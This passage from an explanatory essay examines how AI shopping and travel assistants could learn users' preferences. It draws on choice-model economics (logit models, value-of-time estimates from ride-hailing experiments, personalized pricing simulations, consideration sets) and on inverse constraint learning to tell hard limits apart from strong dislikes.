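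The researchers then built CoShop, a test in which language models recommend clothes, films and books to simulated users. Each user is based on a real customer, and the right answer is an item the customer bought or rated highly. At the start, the user can talk about only a few of that item's features, on average 4 out of 37 for clothes. The assistant has five turns to bring up more by asking, showing or explaining, whichever the feature requires. It then recommends five items, and the user picks one based on the features they have learned to care about.

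Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the full list of preferences from the start, but when it had to help the user work them out, the user ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% with users who could answer any question, and 27.7% with users who also needed examples and explanations. The best result from any of the five models was GPT-5.2's 56% on clothes. No model uncovered more than 54% of the users' preferences on average. All five are now several versions behind the best models.

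The models made some avoidable mistakes. All of them asked questions and showed items, but none volunteered explanations of technical features. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm things users had already said. When the models showed an item, they tended to describe only the features the user had mentioned, so the user learned nothing new. Replacing GPT-4.1 Mini's descriptions with complete ones raised its accuracy from 36% to 46%.

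Giving the models the user's purchase history barely helped, and for clothes it made both of the tested models less accurate. This is some evidence against relying on past choices. However, the models received the history as text, which they are often bad at learning from, and nobody fitted a choice model to it.

CoShop is also harder than most real shopping because only one item counts as correct, while a real customer might be just as happy with a similar sweater.

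### The choice modeller's reply

A choice modeller could accept these results and still believe in fixed coefficients, because the simulated users in both studies have them. In ReSHAPE, the user's utility function is the same before and after they see a plan. In CoShop, the user's preferences are the features of an item chosen in advance, so "constructing" a preference means becoming aware of it. The experiments model people who discover their trade-offs late, and do not show that people lack them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real users may change their preferences as they see options, and that their method cannot measure this. The modeller can also use each plan a user accepts or rejects as a new observation for fitting a logit.

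Context effects, in which the other options on the list change people's preferences, are a more serious challenge. Suppose the assistant adds flight C, which costs $280 and takes five hours, so it is more expensive and slower than flight B. Experiments on the attraction effect have found that such an option can make people more likely to choose B. But in the logit with the original coefficients, adding C lowers the probability of B from 0.55 to 0.46.

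*Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) explains that no random utility model can produce the attraction effect. In such a model, anyone who chooses B from all three flights prefers it to A, and so would also have chosen it from the original two. Adding C can therefore never increase B's share. The mixed logit can approximate any random utility model, but it cannot produce the effect either, because it still gives each person tastes that do not depend on the list.

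Modellers can drop that assumption. In the universal logit, which McFadden and colleagues introduced in 1977, the utility of each option may depend on every other option. The model can reproduce any pattern of choices, so it predicts nothing about a new list unless the analyst restricts it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepHalo* that the number of possible interactions also grows exponentially with the length of the list. Their neural network lets the analyst limit how many options can interact at once. In marketing, Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan show in *Extending Compromise Models* how to extend models of the compromise effect (people's tendency to pick the middle option) to other context effects.

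Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, offer a simpler version, in which the coefficients shift with the average attributes of the options on the list:

β(list) = β + A × x(average)

The matrix A records how the average level of each attribute changes the weight on every attribute, including itself. In an invented example, a diner choosing between two fast-food restaurants gives speed a weight of 2 and the wine list a weight of 0. When both restaurants are expensive, the weights are 0 and 2. With one restaurant of each kind, both weights are 1. Analysts can estimate such a model from ordinary choice data, but it needs 20 coefficients for four attributes and 72 for eight.

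In hotel bookings, Tomlinson and Benson found that people who saw more hotels on sale were willing to pay more. They warn that this is only a correlation. Hotels may advertise more discounts in expensive weeks, when everyone has to pay more anyway.

Modelling context effects improves predictions. But if adding flight C makes the user more likely to buy B, a model can predict what they will choose with and without C, and this doesn't tell us which choice they would be happier with. An assistant that decides what goes on the list cannot treat the user's pick as independent evidence of what they wanted.

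The modeller can also reply that many travel decisions are too familiar for this to matter much. Slovic limits his account to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. He also reports that the reversals between bets finally disappeared in markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results, and paid heavily for inconsistency.

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, studied how experience makes preferences more stable. They paid 84 students to listen to annoying noises that varied in loudness, length and payment, a trade-off similar to accepting a longer flight for a lower fare. In the first stage, one group only read descriptions of the noises, a second also heard them, a third chose between two noises when one was clearly the better deal, and a fourth faced real trade-offs, such as a louder noise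 for more money. All of them then chose between pairs of new noises. Preferences stabilized fastest in the fourth group. In two further studies, making choices and repeating them also increased stability.

A traveller who flies home every month has probably worked out how much they would pay to save three hours on that route, and an assistant can look for the answer in their bookings. Someone considering their first night train hasn't had that practice. They would probably learn more from comparing a $140 bed with a $180 flight than from seeing an option that is better in every way, and the preference they form may last until their next trip.

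## How much the value of time varies between people and between trips

Estimating each user's value of time is worthwhile only if people differ so much that an average would mislead and each person is consistent enough for past trips to predict new ones. Two large studies of ride-hailing apps show that riders differ a lot, but also that the value of a saved minute depends heavily on the trip.

### Where a value of time comes from

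The economist Gary Becker argued in 1965 that everything people consume takes time as well as money. A two-hour film with a $20 ticket costs $70 in total to someone who could have spent that time earning $25 an hour. If people could work as many hours as they liked, and cared only about what they earned and bought, saving an hour would be worth their after-tax hourly wage.

In practice, most employees earn nothing extra by getting home early. Hours also differ in how pleasant they are. In 1971, the economist A. C. DeSerpa separated the value of having an hour free from the value of spending it on a particular activity:

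Value of saving an hour = value of a free hour − value of the hour as now spent

Suppose a traveller values a free hour at $35. On a flight with a good film, the traveller values each hour on board at $5, so saving an hour is worth $30. Next to a crying baby, each hour on board is worth −$10, so saving an hour is worth $45. The traveller's tastes are the same on both flights, so the value of time depends on the situation as well as the person.

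### Arriving early, late or unpredictably

The time of arrival matters too. In 1982, Kenneth Small, who later worked on the California toll-lane study, published a model of commuters that includes schedule delay, which means arriving earlier or later than one wants. In the model, lateness carries a penalty for each minute, plus a fixed penalty for being late at all.

Suppose a traveller has a meeting at 9:00. An hour of travelling costs them $30, an hour of being early $15, and an hour of being late $60, plus $20 if they are late at all. The table shows how much more they would pay for a train that leaves at the same time as a slower one but arrives 15 minutes sooner.

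| Slower train arrives | Faster train arrives | Worth of the faster train | Implied value of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:30 | 8:15 | $3.75 | $15 |
| 9:05 | 8:50 | $30.00 | $120 |
| 9:30 | 9:15 | $22.50 | $90 |

An analyst who sees only fares and durations would think this traveller's value of time varies erratically. The costs in the example are invented, but *The importance of being early* uses travel surveys from six metropolitan regions and traffic data from the Twin Cities in Minnesota to confirm that commuters mind being early less than being late.

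The same costs explain why people dislike unreliable transport. A train that always arrives at 8:50 costs this traveller $2.50 in waiting. Another train arrives at 8:40 four days in five and at 9:30 on the fifth. Its average arrival time is also 8:50, but its average cost is $14 because of the one late day.

### The Lyft experiments

The value of time is hard to measure from ordinary booking data because ride-hailing apps raise their prices when many people want a car. Goldszmidt, List and colleagues avoided this problem in *The Value of Time in the United States* (2020) by running two experiments on customers of Lyft, an American ride-hailing company where three of the researchers worked.

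The first experiment ran for eight weeks from December 2015 in nine cities, with 720,059 customers who opened the app 5.2 million times. Lyft randomly assigned each customer to normal or longer waits, and to lower, normal or higher prices. The app lengthened waits by ignoring the nearest drivers, which added 1.6 minutes on average, and changed prices by adjusting the surcharge for busy periods. The price changes moved the average fare by only about 2%, but the sample was large enough to measure even small changes in behaviour.

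A 1% longer wait reduced ride requests by 0.043%, and a 1% higher price reduced them by 0.59%. A 1% longer wait therefore put off as many customers as a 0.072% higher price. The average wait was 3.08 minutes and the average fare was $13.83, so customers treated 1.85 seconds of waiting like one extra cent. This puts the value of their time at $19.38 an hour, about 75% of the average after-tax wage in these cities. Federal guidance at the time implied at most $14.20 an hour.

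The second experiment, in 2017, covered another 9.7 million sessions in ten areas. Lyft made waits at least 60, 150 or 240 seconds longer in randomly chosen places and hours. It did not randomize prices, so the experiment could not be used to estimate a dollar value of time, but a 1% longer wait again reduced requests by an average of 0.043%. The reduction was larger where the normal wait was longer. It was at most 0.018% where the normal wait was one minute and at least 0.23% where it was ten minutes. Because the second effect is more than ten times the first, each extra minute also reduced requests more when the wait was already long.

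The dollar values below come from the first experiment.

| Circumstances | Value of an hour |
|---|---|
| All sessions | $19.38 |
| Weekdays | nearly $20 |
| Weekends | about $18 |
| Weekday commuting hours | above $24 |
| No rain or snow | $19.04 |
| Snow | $26.56 |

The value of time was also about 20% higher in central business districts than in the suburbs. It was clearly higher during rush hour than at other times, by about 50%, but the difference between weekdays and weekends was small enough to be due to chance.

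Lyft randomized waits and prices, but it could not randomize the weather or the hour at which people travel. Time might therefore seem more valuable at rush hour only because busier people ride then. Goldszmidt and colleagues adjusted for which customers ride when, and the differences between times of day remained. The higher value downtown, however, may partly reflect who goes there.

Price sensitivity also depends on who pays. A 1% higher price reduced requests by 0.40% among customers with a business profile and by 0.61% among the rest, presumably because employers often cover business rides. An assistant that learned a user's tastes from trips paid for by an employer would overestimate what the same user wants to spend on a holiday.

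### The Prague auctions

The Lyft experiments measured averages for groups of riders. In *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time*, Buchholz, Doval and colleagues (2025) could estimate individual riders' values because Liftago, a taxi app in Prague, unusually lets riders choose among drivers' bids. The app typically invites four nearby drivers to bid for each ride request. The rider sees each bidder's price, waiting time, car and rating, and picks one or none. In 58% to 70% of these auctions, depending on the time of day, the rider had to choose between paying less and waiting less.

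The data cover 1.9 million requests and 5.2 million bids, from 113,916 riders between September 2016 and June 2018. Unlike old booking confirmations, they include every offer a rider turned down.

Drivers may bid more when they know demand is high, for instance after a concert, and this would make riders look less sensitive to price than they are. To correct for this, the researchers used the fact that some drivers consistently bid more than others, and that chance largely determines which drivers are near a rider. They then fitted a mixed logit to weekday rides. In this model, each rider's coefficient on waiting is a personal part plus adjustments for the time of day, the pickup point and the destination.

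The average value of time was $13.21 an hour, or $14.05 in the paper's detailed results. Both figures are above the average Prague wage of about $9.50 an hour, but people who take taxis tend to earn more, and riders who answered a survey reported earning an average of $15.23. Riders in the top quarter valued their time about 3.5 times as highly as those in the bottom quarter. The next table splits riders at the median of each coefficient.

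| Riders | Value of an hour |
|---|---|
| Less sensitive to price, more sensitive to waiting | $22.76 |
| More sensitive to both | $14.66 |
| Less sensitive to both | $13.85 |
| More sensitive to price, less sensitive to waiting | $4.91 |

The two middle groups have nearly the same value of time, although one reacts much more strongly to both price and waiting, so they differ mainly in scale. But the value of time differs by a factor of more than four between the outer groups. The average varies less by time of day, from $12.50 in the evening to $16.09 in the late morning. It varies more by place, from $7.94 outside the city centre to $14.93 in it. Most of the variation, however, comes from lasting differences between riders that neither place nor time explains.

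In *The Value of Time*, an earlier draft of their paper, Buchholz, Doval and colleagues (2020) attribute 78% of the variation in the value of time to differences between people, 10% to places and 9% to times of day. The published version gives no percentages, but also finds that individual differences explain by far the largest share.

The draft also reports about 1.02 million rides by 80,161 people, an average of just under 13 rides each, which is not much evidence about any one person. In Revelt and Train's simulations, the error in the estimates after ten choices was still more than half of what it was with no choices. Many Prague riders must have taken fewer than 13 rides, and the model will have kept their estimates close to the average for all riders.

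### One rider on different days

The model gives each rider one personal coefficient for price and one for waiting, and the calculation then groups similar riders together. If someone is in a hurry on Tuesday and relaxed on Thursday, the model averages the two days. The 4% of variation that the draft leaves unexplained therefore doesn't measure how much one person changes from trip to trip. For the same reason, the 78% is weaker support for learning from past choices than it seems, although it suggests that the value of time depends mostly on the person.

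Buchholz and colleagues tested for such changes separately. They selected rides where only one bid would get the rider there before a full hour, such as 9:00, when meetings tend to start. They compared these with rides where only one bid would arrive before 23 or 53 minutes past the hour, when little starts. The value of time was $28.34 an hour in the first set, 58% higher than the $17.92 in the second. The two sets include partly different riders, so this is not a clean comparison of people with themselves. But many rides that arrive around 9:00 have no deadline, so the effect of a real deadline is probably larger.

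Evidence from Los Angeles suggests that meeting a deadline can matter more to drivers than how much time they save. In *The Value of Urgency*, Bento, Roth and Waxman (2024) studied drivers who could pay to leave a congested motorway for express lanes. They found that 87% of what drivers were willing to pay was for urgency, a fixed amount that did not grow with the time saved, and that the ordinary value of time contributed very little. They attribute the fixed amount to penalties for arriving late, like the fixed penalty in Small's model.

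Suppose a driver would pay $4 to avoid being late for work, plus $12 for each hour saved. If the express lane saves five minutes and gets the driver to work on time, the driver will pay up to $5 to use it. An analyst who divides $5 by five minutes gets $60 an hour. An assistant that used this figure to choose flights would pay up to $180 to save three hours, but without a deadline the driver would pay only $36.

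*Dynamic road pricing and the value of time and reliability*, a study of another toll lane whose price changes with traffic, found that drivers mainly valued reliability rather than urgency, whereas Bento and colleagues found the value of reliability to be negligible. The two motives are hard to separate because people dislike unreliable roads partly for fear of being late. With either explanation, dividing the toll by the minutes saved gives a number that does not apply to trips without a deadline.

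### The highest values depend on an assumption

A mixed logit requires researchers to assume a shape for the distribution of tastes, and that assumption most affects the estimates for people with the highest values of time. Buchholz and colleagues assume that riders' price and waiting coefficients follow a bell curve. The value of time is the waiting coefficient divided by the price coefficient, so it becomes very large when the price coefficient is close to zero.

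For example, if travellers have a coefficient per hour of −0.6 and price coefficients that follow a bell curve with a mean of −0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01, about 4% of them will have a value of time above $120 an hour, and another 2% will seem to enjoy paying more. These people may not exist, because a bell curve has tails whatever the data are like.

Analysts can avoid negative values of time by assuming a lognormal distribution, which allows only positive numbers and has a long right tail. The table compares two distributions of the value of time with the same median and 75th percentile.

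| Assumed shape | Median | 75th percentile | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Share below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | $30 | $45 | $67 | $82 | 9% |
| Lognormal | $30 | $45 | $81 | $121 | 0% |

Choice data could show which shape is right only if enough people had to decide whether to pay $80 or $120 to save an hour, and such offers are rare. The comparison between the top and bottom quarters of Prague riders is more reliable than any claim about the top 1%, because it depends less on the tails of the distribution. Goldszmidt and colleagues avoided the problem by not estimating a distribution, because they considered such assumptions hard to verify, but they therefore had no value for any individual rider.

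The assumed distribution matters most for users who have made few recorded choices. If a new user's first two choices are both expensive, a long-tailed prior lets the estimate of their value of time rise much further than a bell curve does. An assistant should therefore be cautious about spending a lot of money based on a very high estimate.

### From ten commutes to a holiday

Suppose an assistant has watched a user choose taxis on ten mornings and must now book a holiday flight. The evidence so far gives several reasons not to reuse the value of time estimated from the taxi choices. People value time more during commuting hours, and the user probably paid partly to be punctual. The taxi choices also involved minutes, while the flights differ by hours. Goldszmidt and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own evidence, and they also had to assume that an hour of waiting is worth as much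 as an hour in the car. Reweighting their riders to resemble the American population barely changed the average, so applying an estimate to other people may be less of a problem than applying it to other situations.

The commutes are still informative, because someone who pays more than other commuters to save time will probably pay more than other holidaymakers too. The assistant can carry over part of the person's difference from the average commuter. Suppose that commuters value an hour at $24 on average and holidaymakers at $16, roughly the gap between rush hour and other times in the Lyft data. Suppose also that each person differs from these averages by an amount that is the same for all trips, with a standard deviation of $10 across people, plus a separate amount for each kind of trip, with a standard deviation of $8.

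The ten commutes imply that this user values an hour at $36, which is $12 above the average for commuters. Even if that estimate is exact, the assistant cannot tell how much of the $12 is the general tendency and how much applies only to commuting. With bell curves, the best guess for the general part is:

10² / (10² + 8²) × $12 = 0.61 × $12 = $7.30

The user's value of time on holiday is then about $23 an hour, with a standard deviation of $10. Observing a thousand more commutes would not reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from never having observed the user on holiday.

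The correction changes which flight the assistant would buy. Flight B costs $80 more than flight A and saves three hours. At $36 an hour, the time saved is worth $108, so the assistant would buy flight B. At $23 an hour, it is worth about $70, so flight A is the better guess, although there is still a 37% chance that the user would be happier with B.

The standard deviations of $10 and $8 are invented, and they determine the result. To estimate them, a company would need to observe many users on both commutes and holidays. The Prague data show how much the value of time varies between riders in weekday taxis, but not how well a rider's weekday taxi choices predict their choice of flight.

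An assistant can make better estimates if it records the circumstances of each trip, such as who paid and the next appointment in the user's calendar. It could then attribute an expensive ride at 8:40 to the meeting at 9:00. A family holiday may also require four tickets, which turns the $80 into $320, and the assistant cannot learn from the user's past taxi rides how much they value their children's time.

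### What a seller could do with the estimate

A seller that knows how a customer weighs time and money can use this to set the price. Buchholz and colleagues simulated the effects of such pricing on the most common route in their data, for rides between 7 p.m. and midnight. Liftago's drivers currently set fares by bidding, and Liftago keeps 10%. In the simulations, Liftago chooses both what the rider pays and what the driver receives. In the table, riders' surplus is what the rides are worth to riders beyond what they pay.

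| | Current auction | Platform sets prices without personal data | Prices also depend on the wait | Prices depend on each rider's tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that lead to a ride | 63% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| Average fare | $6.18 | $6.63 | $6.51 | $6.57 |
| Platform's profit | $0.42m | $1.17m | $1.18m | $1.26m |
| Drivers' profit | $1.09m | $0.26m | $0.25m | $0.29m |
| Riders' surplus | $1.11m | $0.74m | $0.75m | $0.72m |

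Most of the harm to riders comes from the platform taking control of prices, which cuts their surplus by a third even without personal data. Personalizing those prices then reduces the surplus by only another 2% and leaves 62.5% of riders better off. The platform offers lower fares to people who would otherwise refuse to ride and charges more to those who would ride anyway. The surplus nearly triples for the riders most sensitive to price and waiting, and halves for the least sensitive.

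When the platform knows only how much each rider dislikes waiting, its profit is less than 1% higher than with prices that use no personal data. The increase is 8% when it also knows how sensitive each rider is to price. Users therefore have less to fear from a seller who learns that they value an hour at $30 than from one who learns that they are not very sensitive to price.

The simulations assume that the platform knows these tastes exactly and that riders do not change their behaviour to get lower prices. A real seller would know less, but an assistant might supply the missing information. Vayo, which reads users' old booking confirmations, belongs to the same group as Booking.com. The group would therefore have the data to try setting prices this way, though that is not evidence that it does.

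An independent assistant can keep its estimate from the seller by requesting every flight on a given date and comparing them itself. But the seller still sees what the assistant buys. A seller who recognizes a returning customer and knows which flights it offered can apply Bayes' rule to those purchases, just as the assistant does.

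## Can choices tell a hard limit from a strong preference?

In a logit model, a large enough discount makes up for any drawback, even a 19:00 landing when the traveller has to collect a child at 18:00. An assistant that records this limit as a strong dislike may book the right flights for years, until an unusually large discount outweighs the dislike.

### Five declined flights

Suppose a user has declined a late flight five times, when it would have saved them $40, $50, $60, $75 and $90 and was otherwise the same as the flight they took. The user's price coefficient is −0.05 per dollar.

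Perhaps the user dislikes arriving late, but would put up with it for $150. The dislike then lowers the late flight's utility by 0.05 × 150 = 7.5, and the probability that the user declines a saving of s dollars is:

P(decline) = 1 / [1 + exp(0.05s − 7.5)]

For the five offers, this gives 0.996, 0.993, 0.989, 0.977 and 0.953. Their product, the probability of the whole record, is 0.91. If the user has a hard limit instead, the probability of the record is 1. The record is therefore only weak evidence for a hard limit over a strong preference. An assistant that started with a 50% probability of a hard limit should move to 52%, and one that started at 20% should move to 22%.

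| Dislike of the late flight | Probability of the five refusals | Probability of accepting a $200 saving |
|---|---|---|
| Worth $50 | 0.003 | 0.999 |
| Worth $100 | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| Worth $150 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Worth $300 | over 0.999 | 0.007 |
| Hard limit | 1 | 0 |

The refusals make a mild dislike very unlikely, but they put no upper bound on how strong the dislike could be. Maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate, because a larger dislike always makes the observed choices slightly more probable. A prior based on other users keeps the estimate finite. But the usual mixed logit prior includes only finite dislikes, so the assistant would never conclude that the user has a hard limit, however many refusals it saw.

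The distinction between a hard limit and a strong preference hardly matters for savings of $40 to $90, since the user will almost certainly decline either way. It matters a lot at $200, because a user whose dislike is worth $150 accepts with probability 0.92, while a user with a hard limit never accepts.

If the user also declined the $200 offer, the probability of a limit would rise from 52% to 94%, assuming the only alternative is a dislike worth $150. A dislike worth $300 would lead to the same refusal, and testing for it would take a larger discount. Accepting the offer would show that the user had no limit on that trip, but perhaps only because a grandparent could collect the child that day.

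Offers large enough to distinguish a hard limit from a strong preference are rare. If late flights usually cost $40 to $90 less, the user may never see one that costs $200 less, and seeing more of the usual offers helps little. When the two explanations are equally likely, another $90 offer removes 0.02 bits of uncertainty on average, while a $200 offer removes 0.80.

Buying the ticket to test for a hard limit is also a bad bet. If $150 would make up for the user's dislike, the $200 discount leaves them $50 better off. If they do have a hard limit, they end up with a useless ticket or a child waiting at school. The assistant could instead ask whether they would accept a hypothetical $200 discount, but people do not always keep to the limits they state.

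### Choosing in two stages

Economists and marketing researchers have built models that allow for limits. The best known is from a 1977 paper by the economist Charles Manski, who split a choice into two stages. A person first narrows the available options down to a consideration set, the options they actually weigh, and then chooses from that set. The analyst does not see the set, so the model averages over all the possible ones. Morikawa (1995), in *A Hybrid Probabilistic Choice Set Model with Compensatory and Noncompensatory Choice Rules*, writes the formula as:

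P(i) = Σ P(i | C) × Q(C)

Here Q(C) is the probability that the person's consideration set is C, and P(i | C) is the probability of choosing option i from that set, usually given by a logit model. The sum runs over every possible set with at least one option.

This model can represent a hard limit. Suppose 60% of travellers cannot arrive late, so their consideration set never includes the late flight. The other 40% consider both flights and are equally likely to choose either when the late one saves $50. With the same coefficient per dollar, 20% of all travellers take the late flight when it saves $50, and 37% when it saves $100. As the saving grows further, the share levels off at 40%, whereas in a plain logit it would keep rising towards 100%. A company that had sold enough heavily discounted tickets could see this plateau in its data. It could then use the share of travellers with the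 limit as a prior, but it still wouldn't know which of the users who declined have it.

The sum grows quickly with the number of options. Two flights allow three consideration sets, and ten allow 1,023. Morikawa reduced the work by assuming that each option must pass several independent tests, which lets a computer compare options in pairs instead of listing every set.

Morikawa applied the two-stage model to 600 Japanese students choosing among 18 regions for a holiday. In the model, students considered a region if they had enough information about it and found it attractive enough. This model fitted better than a logit in which everyone considered all 18 regions. But when he estimated both stages from choices alone, attractiveness had no significant effect on which regions students considered. He suspected this was because attractiveness also affected which region they chose, and the data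 could not separate the two effects.

Marketing researchers call the first stage screening. Under a conjunctive rule, an option must pass every test, such as landing before 18:00 and costing less than $300. Under elimination by aspects, a rule the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1972, people take one attribute at a time and drop every option that fails on it. John Hauser and Birger Wernerfelt argued in 1990 that people consider another option only if the expected benefit exceeds the effort of evaluating it.

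If they are right, many screening rules are shortcuts rather than hard limits. A traveller who sets a website's filter to $300 to shorten the list may be happy to learn of an excellent flight at $310. An assistant can easily evaluate hundreds of flights, so it should ignore these shortcuts but respect the 18:00 limit, even though both have the same effect on past choices.

Ignoring limits can also distort estimates of ordinary trade-offs. Cantillo and Ortúzar (2005), in *A semi-compensatory discrete choice model with explicit attribute thresholds of perception*, tested a model in which people reject any option that exceeds a personal threshold. Using real and simulated data, they found that if people have such thresholds, a logit can seriously misestimate the value of time, and that a mixed logit does not fix this. For example, a traveller who values an hour at $30 should accept a flight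 that takes three hours longer but is $150 cheaper. If this traveller refuses because the flight lands after 18:00, a model that includes only price and duration will tend to put the value of an hour above $50.

### Limits that people break

Joffre Swait, in *A non-compensatory choice model incorporating attribute cutoffs* (2001), treats limits as soft. A person has a cutoff for an attribute, such as the latest acceptable arrival time, and can exceed it at a cost in utility. In a simple version:

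U = βx − w × (amount by which the option exceeds the cutoff) + ε

Suppose the cutoff is 18:00, the coefficient per dollar is −0.05, and w is 5 per hour. Landing at 19:00 is then as bad for the traveller as paying an extra $100, and landing at 18:12 is as bad as paying an extra $20. If w is very large, the cutoff works almost like a hard limit, and if w is zero, the model is an ordinary logit. Swait's model fitted data from a stated choice experiment better than a two-stage model did.

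Respondents reported these cutoffs themselves. In *A Multinomial Probit Model with Choquet Integral and Attribute Cut-offs*, Dubey, Cats and colleagues (2021) estimate cutoffs from choices instead, because people may misreport them. This avoids the reporting error but brings back the difficulty with the five refusals, since choices can locate a cutoff only if some options fall on each side of it.

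Swait's results give an assistant reason to doubt that a limit is hard when the user has only mentioned it. A user who says "nothing after six" may mean that a child is waiting or that they would like to be home for dinner. Treating dinner as a hard limit would rule out some worthwhile trade-offs. Treating a waiting child as a mere preference would be worse, so the assistant should probably treat "nothing after six" as hard until it knows the reason.

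### Disliked, ruled out or unseen

When a user never takes a late flight, there is a third possibility, which is that they never noticed it. The three explanations call for different actions:

| Why the user never takes the late flight | Effect of a large discount | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| They dislike it | They take it | Offer it when the discount is large enough |
| They have ruled it out | None | Leave it out |
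| They have not seen it | None, unless they notice it | Show it |

In *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), Francesca Molinari explains that people's choices reveal their preferences if they consider every option, but contain no information about preferences if each person considers only one, because that option determines the choice. Real cases usually lie in between, and an analyst who doesn't know which options people considered needs some further assumption or evidence.

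An assistant can remove part of this uncertainty by recording which flights it showed the user, but it cannot tell from that record which ones the user read. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose*, make the same point about eye-tracking and search rankings, which give clues about what people consider but do not measure it directly.

### Using differences in how people respond

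Abaluck and Adams-Prassl found a way to estimate, from choices alone, which options people consider. It relies on the fact that, in a standard choice model, only differences in utility matter. Suppose travellers can rebook their usual flight or switch to a rival. If they all compare the two, raising the price of the usual flight by $10 should make as many of them switch as cutting the rival's price by $10.

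Now suppose only 40% of travellers compare flights and the rest rebook their usual flight without looking. Half of those who compare choose the rival, so its share is 20%. If the rival cuts its price by $10, 55% of those who compare choose it, and its share rises to 22%. If the usual flight becomes $10 more expensive instead, 55% of those who compare still choose the rival, but some of the other travellers notice the increase and start comparing. This raises the proportion who compare to 43% and the rival's share to 23.65%.

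The analyst sees only the three shares, 20%, 22% and 23.65%. Dividing the last by the second gives 1.075, which is exactly the factor by which attention grew, from 40% to 43%. Many such comparisons show how attention changes with price. Working out the level of attention, here 40%, requires further information, such as knowing that everyone would notice a large enough increase.

The method covers two kinds of model, and hybrids of them. In the first, people either stay with a default or compare every option, as in the example. In the second, each option has an independent chance of being considered, which depends on that option's attributes. Earlier methods usually needed a survey of what people had considered, or a variable, such as advertising, that affected consideration but not preferences. This method allows every attribute to affect both.

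Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested the method in a laboratory, where participants chose from known subsets of ten goods. From the choices alone, it accurately recovered how often each good had been available and what the participants preferred. Conventional models of similar size misestimated how participants responded to price.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl then studied Medicare Part D, the American government's prescription drug insurance, in which over 90% of members keep the same plan each year. If members know about cheaper plans and stay because switching is a nuisance, moving them automatically to a cheaper plan would achieve nothing, because they would opt out. They found that many members were simply not paying attention. Moving everyone to a cheaper plan would bring negligible benefits on average, because people would have to get used to new plans, but the benefits would be large if only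 those who would save at least $300 were moved. An assistant could apply the same reasoning to a user who always books the same airline.

The approach is better at detecting inattention than hard limits, because it relies on attributes that change what people consider. A user who has to be home by 18:00 never considers the late flight, whatever either flight costs, so neither price affects the choice and there is no asymmetry to detect. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026) shows more generally that symmetric responses do not prove that people consider everything. It also gives an example of asymmetry caused by income effects, where a higher price changes people's choices by leaving them with less to spend.

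Changes to the timetable can show that arrival time matters but may not show whether the user has a hard limit. If the airline moves the late flight's arrival from 18:30 to 17:30 and the user immediately starts taking it, a hard limit would explain the switch, but so would a large fixed penalty for being late, like the one in Small's model of commuters.

### Assuming less and learning less

*Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2021) assumes almost nothing about how people form their consideration sets, only that each person considers at least some minimum number of options. Suppose five flights are available and a traveller considers at least four. The chosen flight must then be one of the traveller's two favourites, because the traveller can have overlooked at most one better flight. If the minimum is two, the chosen flight could be any except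 the traveller's least favourite.

Such weak conclusions about each person produce a range of possible preferences for the population rather than a single estimate, but the range can still be informative. Barseghyan and colleagues applied the method to car insurance, where customers choose a deductible, the part of a repair bill they pay themselves. More than three in four households made choices that the model could explain only if they had not considered every deductible. Allowing for this, the data fitted a standard theory of risk with low levels of risk aversion, whereas earlier studies of such choices had often found levels that seemed implausibly high.

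The method does not show why a household considered only some deductibles. The insurer may not have quoted them all, or the household may have had a hard limit and ruled out high deductibles that it could not have paid after an accident.

The method cannot help when there are only two flights. If we assume that the user considers at least two, we have already assumed that the late one is not ruled out. With a minimum of one, every choice fits every possible preference.

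Varying the list of options can also provide more information. *Consider or Choose* (2023) studies a model in which people's choices from every possible list, taken together, fit only one distribution of consideration sets, provided the choices meet two conditions. An assistant could vary the lists it shows, but ten flights make 1,023 possible lists, far more than one person will ever choose from.

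### Learning limits from demonstrations

Robotics researchers face a similar problem when a robot has to learn by watching people. If everyone walks around a spot on the floor, the robot should work out whether the spot is blocked or merely unpleasant. The study of how to infer limits from behaviour is called inverse constraint learning.

Scobee and Sastry (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the robot already knows what people are trying to achieve, such as taking a short path. The probability of a path is then:

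P(path) = exp(R(path)) / Z(C)

R is the path's reward, which plays the role of utility, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all the paths that the limits C allow. A forbidden path has probability zero. This is a logit model whose options are whole paths. Forbidding a path removes it from the denominator and makes the remaining paths more probable. The method therefore searches for the limit that removes the most attractive paths without forbidding any that people took. It adds limits one at a time and stops when another would barely improve the fit.

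For the five declined flights, the method's answer would depend entirely on the reward it started with. If the assistant assumes that the user cares only about price, the five refusals have a probability of about one in nine million, and a hard limit explains them far better. If it assumes a dislike worth $150, their probability is 0.91, and adding a limit barely raises it. The method can find limits because it takes the user's trade-offs as known, but the assistant is unsure of those trade-offs.

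Scobee and Sastry dealt with this problem in one experiment by first recording people crossing an empty room and estimating the reward from their paths. They then put an obstacle on the floor and recorded 16 volunteers walking around it. The method correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it also wrongly marked three open squares as blocked. An assistant could do something similar if it had bookings from before the user's child started school. A user who used to accept late flights to save $40 and now turns them down when they would save $90 has probably acquired a limit, or at least a much stronger reason to be home.

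The method also requires that people never break the limit in the demonstrations. One evening when a grandparent collected the child would be enough to make it miss the limit. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a lenient stopping rule, the method found many limits that did not exist.

Most later methods also assume a known reward, because many combinations of rewards and limits fit the same behaviour (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*). Even with a known reward, several limits may fit equally well, and researchers often choose the smallest.

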